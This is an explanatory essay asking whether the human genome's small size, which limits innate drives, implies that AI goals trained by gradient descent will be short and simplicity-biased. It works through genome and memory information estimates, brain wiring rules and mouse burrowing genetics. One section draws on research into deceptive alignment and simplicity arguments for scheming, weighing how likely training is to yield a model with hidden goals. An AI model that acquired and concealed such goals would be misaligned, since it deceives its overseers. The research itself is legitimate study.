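# Evolution and gradient descent as makers of minds: does the genome's size limit carry over to neural networks?

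## The argument from genome size to an AI's goals

Natural selection produced the human brain, and a training method called gradient descent produces artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Both processes accumulate many small changes that improve some score, without a plan of the finished mind. Because the results of natural selection can already be studied, writers on AI safety often look to it for hints about what training will produce.

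One argument starts from the size of the human genome, which stores less than a gigabyte. Whatever the genome specifies about what people want must therefore be short. Proponents then extend this to AI, claiming that an AI's goals will also be short compared with everything it knows, and that training will tend to find the shorter ones.

### Selection on genomes, gradient descent on weights

An organism's genome is its complete DNA, a chain of chemical letters that cells copy when they divide. Copying errors and, in sexual species, the shuffling of two parents' genes make individuals differ, and the variants whose carriers leave more offspring slowly become more common. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a chatroom conversation between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky estimated that even a fairly good mutation needs hundreds or thousands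 of generations to establish itself in a population.

Selection also shapes the brain only indirectly. It changes which genes are common, and the genes contain a developmental program, a set of rules by which cells grow and connect into a brain. Engineers call this an indirect encoding because it stores rules for generating a network's connections instead of the connections themselves. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated that the human genome is at least a million times too small to list the brain's connections one by one. This limits what evolution can pass on about how to build a brain, and Zador calls the limit the "genomic bottleneck". Once built, the brain learns by other means within a single lifetime. Evolution is therefore a slow outer optimizer that selects learning systems, and each system contains a faster inner learner.

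A neural network consists of simple units joined by numbers called weights, which set how strongly one unit acts on another. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, computes for every weight how a small change would alter that error, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. For a single weight w, with error L and a small step size η, the update is

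w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version of gradient descent, works through the data in small random batches. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that each batch of text adjusts billions or trillions of weights, whereas selection on our ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation.

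Developers of language models usually train them in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict a large body of data, usually text. Later stages often include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system acts and a reward signal makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said that pretraining mostly teaches the system about the world, while the later, smaller round of "fine-tuning" mostly improves what it aims at. He spoke before developers began to use RL heavily to train models that reason at length, so his remark about how they divide computing power between the stages is dated. His account of what each stage does is still a common starting point.

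A mind's world model is what it has learned about how the world is and works. An innate drive is a genetically specified circuit that makes some states rewarding or aversive without prior learning. Zador's examples include sharks' attraction to the smell of blood and rats' aversion to fox urine. Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, treats such drives as the brain's own reward function in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*. He argues that every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, comes directly or indirectly from that function. A learned value is something a person or system has come to want through learning, such as the success of a particular football club. A reflective value is one that its holder endorses after considering it, even against an innate drive, as when a hungry person keeps a religious fast.

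### Description length

Comparing the size of a goal with the size of a body of knowledge requires a common unit. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* defines the bit in its simplest sense, as a slot that can hold one of two values. An object that can take 2ⁿ different patterns holds n bits, whichever pattern it has. DNA has four letters, so each letter holds two bits. Three billion letters make six billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

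That figure is a capacity, and the content may be much smaller. A genome made up of one letter repeated three billion times would fill the same space, yet half a line of text describes it completely. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language, and capacity is only an upper limit on it. Computer scientists make description length precise as Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

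Conditional description length, K(x | y), is the number of extra bits needed to describe x to someone who already has y. Suppose two people share a numbered list of 65,536 (2¹⁶) English words that includes "elephant". One can identify the word to the other with 16 bits. Someone who has never heard of elephants needs an explanation, and even fifty words from the list take 800 bits, assuming the listener understands them all. A commenter under the post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* made the point that a model may represent "elephant" with a single internal direction, but that does not mean anyone could convey the concept to an alien with one 16-bit number.

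The complexity of a goal G, written K(G), is easy to confuse with K(G | W), its complexity given a world model W. K(G) may be large because the goal involves intricate concepts, while K(G | W) is tiny because W already contains those concepts and specifying the goal only requires referring to them.

All such figures depend on the language chosen. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes the usual reply that changing the language adds only a constant, but says it is not clear to him when such constants matter to a given analysis. For neural networks, he often prefers a cruder measure, the number of parameters (mostly weights) that a network uses to perform the task.

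### The five premises

The argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from different writers, some of whom reject other parts, and none of them states it whole.

1. The genome is small, so the innate drives it specifies have a short description.
2. What a person learns about the world is far larger.
3. So a capable mind's goals can be much simpler than its world model.
4. Training a neural network resembles evolution in the respects that matter.
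5. So an AI's goals will be short compared with its knowledge, and simplicity will influence which goals it acquires.

Yudkowsky asserts the first two. He takes the 750 megabytes, guesses that 90% of it is junk and that a tenth of the remainder concerns the wiring of neurons, and arrives at about 7.5 megabytes. The post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* avoids guessing at fractions by counting the complete human genome. It adds the genomes of enough crop species to support an agricultural society and some basic biochemistry, and treats the total as an upper bound on the complexity of human values. The bound holds only for someone with unlimited computing power, who could work out what people grown from those genomes would come to care about.

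Two narrower arguments also support the first premise. In a comment under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one reader points out that every innate link between a bodily state and a response takes up some DNA, and that having only about 25,000 genes for the entire body limits the number of such links. AI researcher Alex Turner reaches a similar view without relying on gene counts. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he argues that the genome has no access to the concepts a brain will later learn, and infers that it hardcodes relatively simple machinery.

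To support the second premise, Yudkowsky observes that the spinal cord alone, with some 70 million neurons, probably holds more information than the 7.5 megabytes of wiring code, and that a human brain learns from "some terabytes" of data over a lifetime. The brain need not keep most of that data, but the premise requires only a large gap between knowledge and drives, and on his figures the input is more than a hundred thousand times the size of the wiring code.

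The third premise is less secure because the argument can shift between two meanings of "goals", innate drives and the things adults pursue. A commenter on John Wentworth's talk *The Big Picture of Alignment* summarised the genome argument as saying that whatever generates human values, apart from what people learn from their surroundings, is no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. The commenter asked how that fits with the common view that human values are complicated. Wentworth answered by separating the values from their generators. The generators can be simple, but they take in a great deal of data from the world, so the values they produce need not be. The third premise therefore follows from the first two if "goals" means innate drives. If it means the things adults pursue, the premise needs a further argument about how much of an adult's values comes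 from experience.

Carlsmith raises a different difficulty in *Scheming AIs* (2023), the longer report that includes his text on simplicity. Comparing the length of a goal with the length of a world model assumes that the two can be told apart inside the mind. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is separate from the general-purpose machinery for pursuing it, with a "messy" kind in which desires, habits, beliefs and skills are mixed together. One of his examples is an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. However hard he tries, he will probably do the job worse than an equally able man who enjoys it, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals and what distracts him. In a person like that, there is no obvious way to separate the goal from the world model in order to measure each. Carlsmith suspects that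 humans fall somewhere between the two kinds.

Several of these writers accept a loose version of the fourth premise. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose signal is the number of offspring, and suggests renaming the supervised learning of neural networks "supervised evolution", since it has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. If Anyone Builds It likewise says that natural selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. Both sources also stress that learning changes the connections themselves, while evolution reaches them only through the genome. Yudkowsky accepts the first two premises but rejects the fourth, because he denies that gradient descent on a very large network could ever yield anything like an evolved human with 7.5 megabytes of wiring code and a childhood. Carlsmith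 uses an evolutionary analogy for how an AI's goals might change, but he lists among its defects that evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which learn values, and never selects the values directly.

The fifth premise has support that does not come from biology. Hubinger, as Carlsmith reports, approximates the complexity of a goal-directed model as a sum:

complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimization procedure + complexity of the goal.

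If rival models share the first two terms, only the goal can make one simpler than another. Hubinger also thinks that a trained model's goal may be a pointer to something in its world model. He compares this to a duckling that has no inborn picture of its mother and attaches itself to the first thing it sees. The argument also depends on simplicity bias, the tendency of a learning process to find solutions with short descriptions before longer ones that fit equally well. The reason for such a bias that Carlsmith finds most persuasive is that a solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward.

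Carlsmith doubts, however, that goals differ enough in simplicity for the bias to matter much. In his example, a network has a trillion parameters and a world model containing 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, any of which could serve as a goal. A 50-bit label is enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept rather than the simplest one takes at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. A very strong preference for simplicity would also imply that, if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal available, a system might end up with it after training that concerned only gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. His estimate is consistent with the first half of the fifth premise, since a 50-bit pointer is short compared with a trillion-parameter store of knowledge, but it weakens the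 second half, that this shortness decides much.

Neither Hubinger's sum nor the pointer involves a genome, so someone who accepts them can reach the fifth premise without the first four. A commenter under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that any effective learning algorithm needs a strong simplicity bias anyway, which makes it unclear whether the genetic bottleneck contributes anything to whatever simplicity human values have. The genome can still provide a precedent, a case in which short innate instructions gave rise to a mind with a very large world model. How strongly this precedent bears on AI depends on the fourth premise.

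### One difference, two conclusions

The most obvious objection to the fourth premise is that a neural network has no genome. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, rather than through a small set of instructions for building the network. Writers who agree on this have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

Some conclude that an AI's values will be harder to shape than a child's. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome bottleneck pushed evolution towards simple solutions such as genuine friendliness, and that gradient descent isn't pushed as strongly towards simplicity. The post on low-dimensional bottlenecks likewise argues that an outside observer can learn human motives only because evolution compressed them.

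The same fact can also suggest that an AI's values will be easier to shape. Training can adjust a network that already has the relevant concepts, whereas evolution could alter what people want only by changing the recipe for a brain before that brain had learned anything. Engineers also choose what to reward. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* contrasts parents, who have little control over a child's inner rewards, with AI programmers, who "get to write the reward function however they want". The two camps disagree about whether the bottleneck kept human values within a narrow range of simple forms or mainly kept evolution from specifying what it selected for.

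## How much information a genome carries about a brain

Two of the five premises are that the genome's instructions for what people want are short, and that what a person learns about the world is far larger. Counting bits gives a rough test of both, though the result depends a good deal on what one counts.

### Listing the brain's connections

Zador begins with the genome's full capacity, 6 × 10⁹ bits. For the brain, he assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, a synapse being the junction through which one neuron acts on another. The plainest way to record the wiring is to number the neurons and write down, for every synapse, the number of the neuron it leads to. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ bits, or about 37, so the complete list needs

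10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador's factor of a million rounds this up a little.

The list includes unnecessary information, because the order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't affect the wiring. Fixing an order takes log₂(1000!) bits, about 8,500 per neuron or 8.5 per synapse. Leaving the order out lowers the brain's figure by just under a quarter, to about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and the ratio to about 470,000. But Zador's figure also leaves out differences in strength between synapses. The essayist Gwern, in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, cites an estimate of a little over 4.7 bits for the strength of one synapse. Including it would raise Zador's total by about 13%.

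Other counts also find a large gap under different assumptions. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, allow only one bit per synapse and still find that the brain needs about 17,000 times what the genome can store. Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022), in *Constructive connectomics*, put the mouse genome at less than a gigabyte and a list of the mouse brain's connections at 10 terabytes or more. They add that vertebrates form the brain's basic wiring before birth, when almost no information reaches it from the outside world, so the instructions for that wiring have to fit into the fertilised egg.

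The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Nine bits are enough to number its neurons, so by the same method its complete wiring takes about 63,000 bits, less than 8 kilobytes. Zador notes that the worm's genome has room to specify every connection, and that worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. If each neuron had a thousand synapses and every base were used for the list, a genome of human size could specify the wiring of roughly 330,000 neurons at most.

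The count shows that the human genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. The wiring may still contain much less information than such a list, because regular wiring has a short description however many connections it has. In Zador's example, the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours is enough to wire a grid of any size.

Nachev and colleagues go further and argue that much of the brain's organisation must differ from person to person, because the genome cannot specify it in detail. In their account, development starts from partly random connections, and learning from feedback tunes them until they work. Their best evidence comes from the 30-neuron circuit that drives the lobster's gut, which produces the same rhythm with different settings in different animals. The genome's limited size alone would not support their conclusion, since a short set of rules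 could in principle build the same enormous brain every time.

If they are right about the randomness, some unknown part of the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits comes from accidents of growth, which nobody inherits or learns. Description length counts this chance variation as information because a random sequence has no short description. The comparison between knowledge and drives therefore can't rely on the factor of 600,000 to measure how much more people learn than they are born with.

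### Four sizes for one genome

The usual figure of 750 MB is the raw size of one copy of the genome. Most human cells carry two copies, one from each parent, and Asimov Press calculates a total of 1.51 GB for a woman and 1.49 GB for a man, whose Y chromosome is shorter than the X.

The compressed size is smaller, with published savings ranging from about 25% to more than 99%, depending on whether the program uses a reference genome. Without one, the best programs shrink a single copy by about a quarter, to some 560 MB, and the nearly identical second copy should add little. The programs that save 99% store only one person's differences from the reference, which take less than 120 million bits, or 15 MB. This is a conditional description length, given a standard human genome. It is suitable for a hospital archive but not for the argument about drives, because it leaves out any instruction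 that all humans share, presumably including those for hunger and fear.

Even a compressed genome may contain a lot of DNA that does nothing. Only about 1% of human DNA codes for proteins, while half or more is repeated sequences. The useful share lies somewhere in between and is hard to measure, partly because the stretches that switch genes on and off can be far from the genes they control, sometimes inside another gene. To get around this, Asimov Press proposes defining the useful part as the shortest DNA that would still grow into a person who looks and behaves the same. It guesses that between 75% and 98% of the genome could be cut, leaving 60 to 750 MB, but its calculation counts the two bits per base twice. The same guess gives 30 to 375 MB when calculated correctly. Asimov Press adds that nobody knows the true value.

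The part that concerns the brain is smaller still, and the figure most often quoted for it is Yudkowsky's 7.5 MB. He offered it as an illustration in his dialogue with Alexander, who had asked how evolution's way of searching differs from gradient descent. Yudkowsky answered that the difference lay in the size of the information bottleneck. He supposed that a tenth of our DNA is not junk and that a tenth of that is for neural wiring, introducing these fractions with "let's say" and citing nothing for either. The first is reasonable, since it is close to a common estimate of how much of the human genome natural selection keeps intact. The second is harder to defend, or even define, because many genes work in several organs and cannot be assigned to the brain or to the rest of the body. If the functional share of one copy of the genome is between 2% and 25%, and the brain's share of that is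 between a tenth and all of it, the result runs from 1.5 MB to nearly 190 MB. The figure is better read as a guess that could be off by a factor of ten or more, although Yudkowsky later speaks of "7.5MB of brain-wiring information" as though it were known.

The 7.5 MB also has to cover everything innate about the brain, not just motivation. Yudkowsky's example comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. They do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers, and better when a problem with the same logic is about catching cheats. He accepts the conventional explanation that humans have a built-in aptitude for detecting cheats. The instructions for that aptitude have to share the space with those for seeing, moving and breathing. Yudkowsky does not estimate how much of the 7.5 MB goes to drives.

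So the premise that innate drives have a short description is right in one sense. If they are inherited only through DNA, their description can take up at most 750 MB. It almost certainly takes up much less, though nobody has measured how much less.

### The cell that reads the genome

A common objection to all of these figures is that DNA means nothing without a cell to read it. The length of a description always depends on the language it is written in, and here the living cell serves as the language. A Tetris game file may take only 6.5 kilobytes, but it is useless without the right console. Similarly, a bare sequence of bases would not tell an alien how to build a human, and a lizard's DNA in a human egg would probably not grow into a lizard.

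The genome contains the instructions for most of the machinery that reads it, including the enzymes that copy DNA and the components of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, so the raw count already includes these instructions. But an egg also inherits physical structures from its mother, and biologists still debate how much information these hold beyond what is in the DNA.

Steven Byrnes has a different reply, which would work even if the cell contributed a great deal. A counter-espionage officer who intercepts a spy's note containing only the number 85 can't tell what it means, but does learn that the spy is telling his superiors very little they did not already know. The size of a genome likewise limits how much it can add to what cell chemistry already determines. Byrnes gives the example of a link from one group of neurons in the hypothalamus to another in the brainstem, which reduces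 the energy a malnourished person's body spends on generating heat. Protein chemistry does not favour this link over countless useless ones, such as one from malnutrition to goosebumps, so some stretch of DNA must specify it.

The count therefore limits another conditional description length, this time given a working egg cell. That is the right quantity for asking how many separate drives evolution could install. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to write the same drives as a computer program, because the engineer would also have to supply the cell's contribution. Guesses at the size of that contribution, such as 1 to 10 MB of code, are not based on any calculation. An addition of that size could more than double a total of 7.5 MB, though it would hardly matter beside 750 MB.

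Byrnes argues that decoding a genome, however elaborate the process, cannot create useful design information. This answers a related objection, which treats the genome as a seed. The video game Minecraft uses procedural generation to grow an entire landscape from one short number, and development likewise grows a brain with far more structure than its DNA lists. Some people conclude that the genome's size doesn't limit how complex the brain can be. But suppose someone wants a particular arrangement of Minecraft blocks at a particular spot, and describing it takes 100 bits. They would have to try something like 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find one that produces it, and a number that picks one seed out of 2¹⁰⁰ is itself 100 bits long. Protein folding is similar. Simulating it takes enormous computing power, but random DNA yields proteins that fold into useless shapes, so the information that makes a protein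 useful has to be in the DNA.

Byrnes makes an exception for learning. DNA can build a learning algorithm that, over the years, can accumulate far more useful information than the DNA contained, much as a modest amount of source code can train a neural network whose weights fill terabytes.

This exception covers two different cases. A child who learns a language takes in bits from outside that add to the description length of what she knows, while a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself takes in nothing beyond the rules. Zador's example of a very short wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. Gwern estimates that the trained network of AlphaGo Zero, which learned this way, takes up about 300 MB, but its shortest description is hardly longer than the code that trained it plus any random numbers that code used. Self-play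 added the result of a long computation, which is very useful to anyone who cannot repeat it, but it added almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense. Learning from the world, unlike self-play, allows a person's knowledge to outgrow the genome in this strict sense.

Experience can influence a trait without supplying its content. Yudkowsky mentions animals that grow thicker fur when the weather turns cold. The weather supplies little more than a yes or no. The design of the fur, the temperature sensor and the link between them are all innate, which makes this arrangement more complicated to specify than fur that grows whatever the weather. He thinks much of human moral development works similarly, with upbringing activating components that the genome has already specified. To the extent that he is right, counting everything that depends on upbringing as learned overstates how much people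 learn.

Humans could apparently have had a genome larger than 750 MB. Zador points out that the human genome is about average for a mammal, while the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. He suggests that the small capacity may even be an advantage, because it favours general wiring rules over special cases. Even a genome as large as the lungfish's would be too small, by a factor of about 15,000, to list the human brain's connections.

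A longer genome need not contain more instructions, either, because copying errors limit how many instructions a species can maintain. Suppose that a parent leaves R offspring, that each letter has a probability μ of changing when it is copied, and that L letters matter, so that a change to any of them does harm. The expected number of offspring with no damage is

R(1 − μ)ᴸ.

This number must be at least 1 for intact copies to last, so L can be no larger than about ln R / μ. With ten offspring and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 230 letters. Real error rates are far lower, at less than one mistake per billion letters according to Asimov Press, so the limit is correspondingly higher. The limit doesn't apply to junk DNA, because errors in it do no harm, so a genome can grow without carrying more instructions.

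The formula is too strict for species that reproduce sexually. In an example from Asimov Press, two parents each have ten harmful mutations in different places. Some of their children might get thirteen and others only seven, and those with seven are more likely to pass on their genes. Natural selection can also reduce the error rate, until the benefit of further reductions is too small to outweigh chance. Evolution can therefore shift the genomic bottleneck to some degree, and the bottleneck is better understood as a limit on working instructions than as a fixed number of bases.

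### What a person retains

Yudkowsky's terabytes measure what reaches the brain over a lifetime, and the brain keeps only part of that as knowledge. One way to estimate how much it keeps is to count synapses. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, reports counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses and matching estimates of memory capacity. He objects that the brain is highly redundant and that not all of these synapses necessarily add to memory. Epilepsy surgery offers some support for his objection. Gwern notes that patients typically recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum.

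In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) tested people rather than the brain's hardware, measuring how quickly they took information into long-term memory and how quickly they lost it. In the main results, which Gwern reproduces, readers went through 180 words a minute and retained about 0.4 bits per word. That is 1.2 bits per second, or 1.8 × 10⁹ bits over the waking hours of 70 years. Picture recognition gave 2.3 bits per second, or 3.4 × 10⁹ bits over the same period.

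Those totals ignore forgetting. If memory gains r bits per second and loses a fraction λ of its contents every second, it stops growing when the losses equal the gains, at r/λ bits. Landauer's central values were r = 2 and λ = 10⁻⁹, which give a plateau of 2 × 10⁹ bits. He calculated that a person would have 1.4 × 10⁹ bits after 70 years. A separate method, based on how many words people know, gave 0.5 × 10⁹. He concluded that an adult's memory contains around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB.

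Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a similar estimate for a single domain. They define what a speaker has learned as a drop in uncertainty,

H[R] − H[R | D],

where H[R] is the learner's uncertainty about some feature of the language at the start, and H[R | D] is what remains after hearing the data D. They then add up five kinds of knowledge.

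| What an English speaker knows | How they estimate it | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
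| Grammar | groupings of words in 111 textbook sentences | 697 | 134–1,394 |

The two bits for word frequency come from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6% of the time, about as often as expected if they sorted words into four levels of frequency. For grammar, Mollica and Piantadosi counted the ways the words of a sentence could group together. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so specifying the right one takes one bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits.

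Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a speaker's knowledge of language totals about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 MB, which means a child retains nearly 2,000 bits about language every day for 18 years. Word meanings account for 96% of the total, and their share rests on the boldest assumptions. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a small region in an abstract space of 300 dimensions and use the distances between 10,000 nouns in a word database to estimate how much each dimension contributes. They leave out several things speakers know, including intonation, the conventions of conversation and the voices of particular people.

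Their estimate for word meanings depends heavily on what they take to be innate. The lower limit assumes that people are born with the concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which, a view the philosopher Jerry Fodor favoured. Matching 40,000 words to 40,000 ready-made concepts takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or 553,809, less than a twentieth of the best guess of 12 million. Storing the concepts themselves in the genome would take more than those 12 million bits, which would fit into 7.5 MB several times over. The best guess allows 300 bits per meaning, but these can pick out a meaning only for someone who already has the 300-dimensional space, so the genome would have to specify that space as well.

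These results cast doubt on the premise that people learn far more than their genes specify. Landauer's estimate of human memory, 10⁹ bits, is only a sixth of the genome's raw capacity. If a tenth of the genome is functional, memory is less than twice as large as the functional part. Memory is 17 times as large as Yudkowsky's 7.5 MB of wiring code, whereas he compared that code with the terabytes that enter the brain and got a factor of more than a hundred thousand. The gap of 17 could disappear if either of his two fractions is too low by a factor of ten or so.

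These figures do not show that genes contribute more than learning does, because the 750 MB is an upper limit, most of which may be junk, while Landauer's figure is an estimate of what people actually retain. His tests of reading and picture recognition also leave out much of what people learn, such as how to walk, catch a ball or recognise objects from any angle. When Hunter challenged the figure in 1988, Landauer described it in the title of his reply as an estimate of "how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities".

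The evidence on the size of that remainder is only indirect. Gwern cites Eric Drexler, who writes on the future of AI, as observing that computer vision models of around 500 MB came close to or exceeded human performance on many tasks. That suggests that a person's visual skill could take up several times as much space as Landauer's total, although engineers can often compress such networks a great deal. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* reports an estimate by Wolff based on the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which fits on two compact discs. He simply assumes that the everyday facts a person knows but the encyclopaedia omits roughly balance the entries the person does not know. His estimate therefore comes to something over a gigabyte, about ten times Landauer's figure.

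An argument by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, quoted by Gwern, suggests a far larger quantity. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so something would have to set around 10⁵ synapses every second. Hinton thinks only sensory input is rich enough to do this, and infers that the brain puts much of its effort into learning the general structure of what it perceives. His argument assumes that experience has to set most of the synapses. Merkle's point about redundancy calls this into question, as does any wiring that genes or chance can set without experience. If Hinton is right, people learn many thousands of times more information than the genome can hold. On Landauer's figure, the premise holds only if innate drives take up a small fraction of the genome. That is likely, but these counts do not establish it.

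## Evolution as an outer optimizer acting through development

Natural selection can change a brain only by changing the genome's rules for building it. If Zador is right that a small genome favours general rules, those rules should produce wiring that suits many tasks. Several groups have tested parts of this idea on artificial networks, with mixed results.

### From gene to behaviour and back

A mutation in a sperm or egg cell changes a mouse's DNA before the mouse has a brain. If the gene affects the brain, the mutation might alter a molecule on the surface of certain neurons, which affects what they connect to, or it might alter how much a synapse strengthens with use. The altered gene influences how the embryo's brain grows, but chance determines many of the details, and experience then changes the connections further. The resulting brain produces behaviour that affects how many young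 the mouse raises, and so how many copies of the mutation it passes on.

Very little of what happens along this chain gets back into the genome. The number of young a mouse leaves sums up its entire life in one figure. A mouse that is good at finding food and bad at avoiding owls may leave as many as a mouse with the opposite strengths, so the figure does not show which behaviour needs to change. Each offspring then receives only half of each parent's genes, so a successful combination soon breaks up. Whatever the mouse learned is lost, because changes in its synapses do not alter the DNA in its sperm or eggs. Zador thinks evolution succeeds only because it has acted on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

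He uses two imaginary species to explain why selection often favours abilities that need no learning. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the two are otherwise alike, the first will displace the second, because more of its young survive that month and it can reproduce sooner. Learning has the advantage when surroundings change within a lifetime. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are.

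### Rules for wiring a brain

The simplest wiring rules are based on position, like the nearest-neighbour rule for a grid. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give a slightly richer version in which neurons come in two colours and connect only to neighbours of the other colour. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, review recent maps of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and conclude that closeness alone does not predict which neurons connect there. Connections depend on the cells' types, because different types make different molecules at their synapses.

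Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, write molecular matching as a formula. Let X be a table of how strongly each neuron expresses each gene, and O a table of how strongly the products of each pair of genes promote a connection. The connection from neuron i to neuron j is then

Wᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b Xᵢₐ Oₐ_b Xⱼ_b,

where the sums run over all pairs of genes a and b. Suppose that O has a single entry other than zero, for one gene in the sending neuron and another in the receiving neuron. Every neuron that expresses the first gene will connect to every neuron that expresses the second. With a thousand neurons of each kind, one entry produces a million connections, and a mutation that changes the entry changes all million.

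Development can also repeat whole circuits. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and Zador points out that its visual and auditory areas have similar wiring although they do different work. Granier and colleagues calculate how much space such repetition could save by comparing three ways of describing a model cortex. The model has 10 areas, each with 10 types of cell and 100 neurons of each type, for a total of 10,000 neurons.

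| What the description contains | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair of neurons connects | 10,000² × 1 | 100,000,000 |
| One of four kinds of connection for each pair of cell types in each pair of areas | 10² × 10² × 2 | 20,000 |
| Four reusable blueprints for pairs of cell types, and a choice of blueprint for each pair of areas | (4 × 10² × 2) + (10² × 2) | 1,000 |

Granier and colleagues report larger totals (10¹⁰, 200,000 and 2,000 bits), but their formulas give the totals in the table. The saving is enormous either way, but it reduces fine control over individual connections. If each blueprint is used for a quarter of the 100 pairs of areas, changing one of its entries affects 250,000 possible connections.

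To alter one chosen synapse, a mutation would need a rule that applied only to that pair of neurons. The neurons would be easy to label, since 37 molecules, each either present or absent, have enough combinations to give every neuron in a human brain its own. But every exception to the general rules takes up DNA, and the genome has room for far fewer exceptions than there are synapses. In the roundworm, evolution can come much closer to adjusting connections separately.

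Evolution has even less direct control over a belief, because the belief does not exist when the brain first forms and the synapses that store it depend on the individual's experience. The hippocampus, for example, contains place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map out of these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate. The map's contents depend on where the rat goes, and the rat forms a new map in each new environment. A mutation could make rats better or worse at mapping, but it could not give a rat the location of a particular barn.

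### How mice inherit a burrow

General rules can still produce very specific behaviour. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022) describes the burrow of the oldfield mouse, which lives in the southeastern United States. A long entrance tunnel leads to a nest chamber, and a second tunnel rises from the nest and stops just below the surface, so the mouse can break out through the top if a predator comes in. In the laboratory the burrow averages 40 cm, half of it entrance tunnel. The closely related deer mouse digs an entrance of about 7 cm and no escape tunnel. Oldfield mice live in open country with little plant cover, and biologists suspect that the elaborate burrow helps them survive there.

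Oldfield mice dig this burrow even if they were born in a laboratory and have never touched soil or watched another mouse dig. They also dig it when deer mice raise them. Oldfield pups start digging at 19 days old, five days before weaning, and their first burrows have the adult shape but are smaller. Deer mice do not start until they are 27 days old. In the wild, the depth of an oldfield burrow varies with the soil, but its length hardly changes.

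The two species can interbreed, so researchers can study how the difference is inherited. First-generation hybrids dig burrows like those of oldfield mice, with an escape tunnel. When these hybrids mate with deer mice, their young dig burrows of every length between those of the two species. A single gene would have produced two distinct groups, so several stretches of DNA must contribute. According to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*, an earlier review, there are probably only a handful, and each affects a separate part of the behaviour, such as how long the entrance is or whether there is an escape tunnel. These stretches didn't have to create the ability to dig, because all mice of this genus dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs.

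Not every difference between wild populations is inherited in this way. Deer mice on islands differ in aggression from those on the mainland, but Hoekstra and Robinson report that the difference disappeared when researchers raised the offspring of both groups in the same laboratory. Differences in burrowing are clearly inherited, but when the earlier review appeared, researchers had not yet identified the mutations responsible or traced their effects on the neural circuits for digging.

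### Generating a large network from a small one

Artificial networks allow researchers to study the step from genome to wiring directly. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network to generate the weights of a large one. The small network is their model of a genome. It receives the labels of two neurons, each a string of binary digits, and its output is the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the complete large network. The aim was to find a small network G that keeps the value of

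J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

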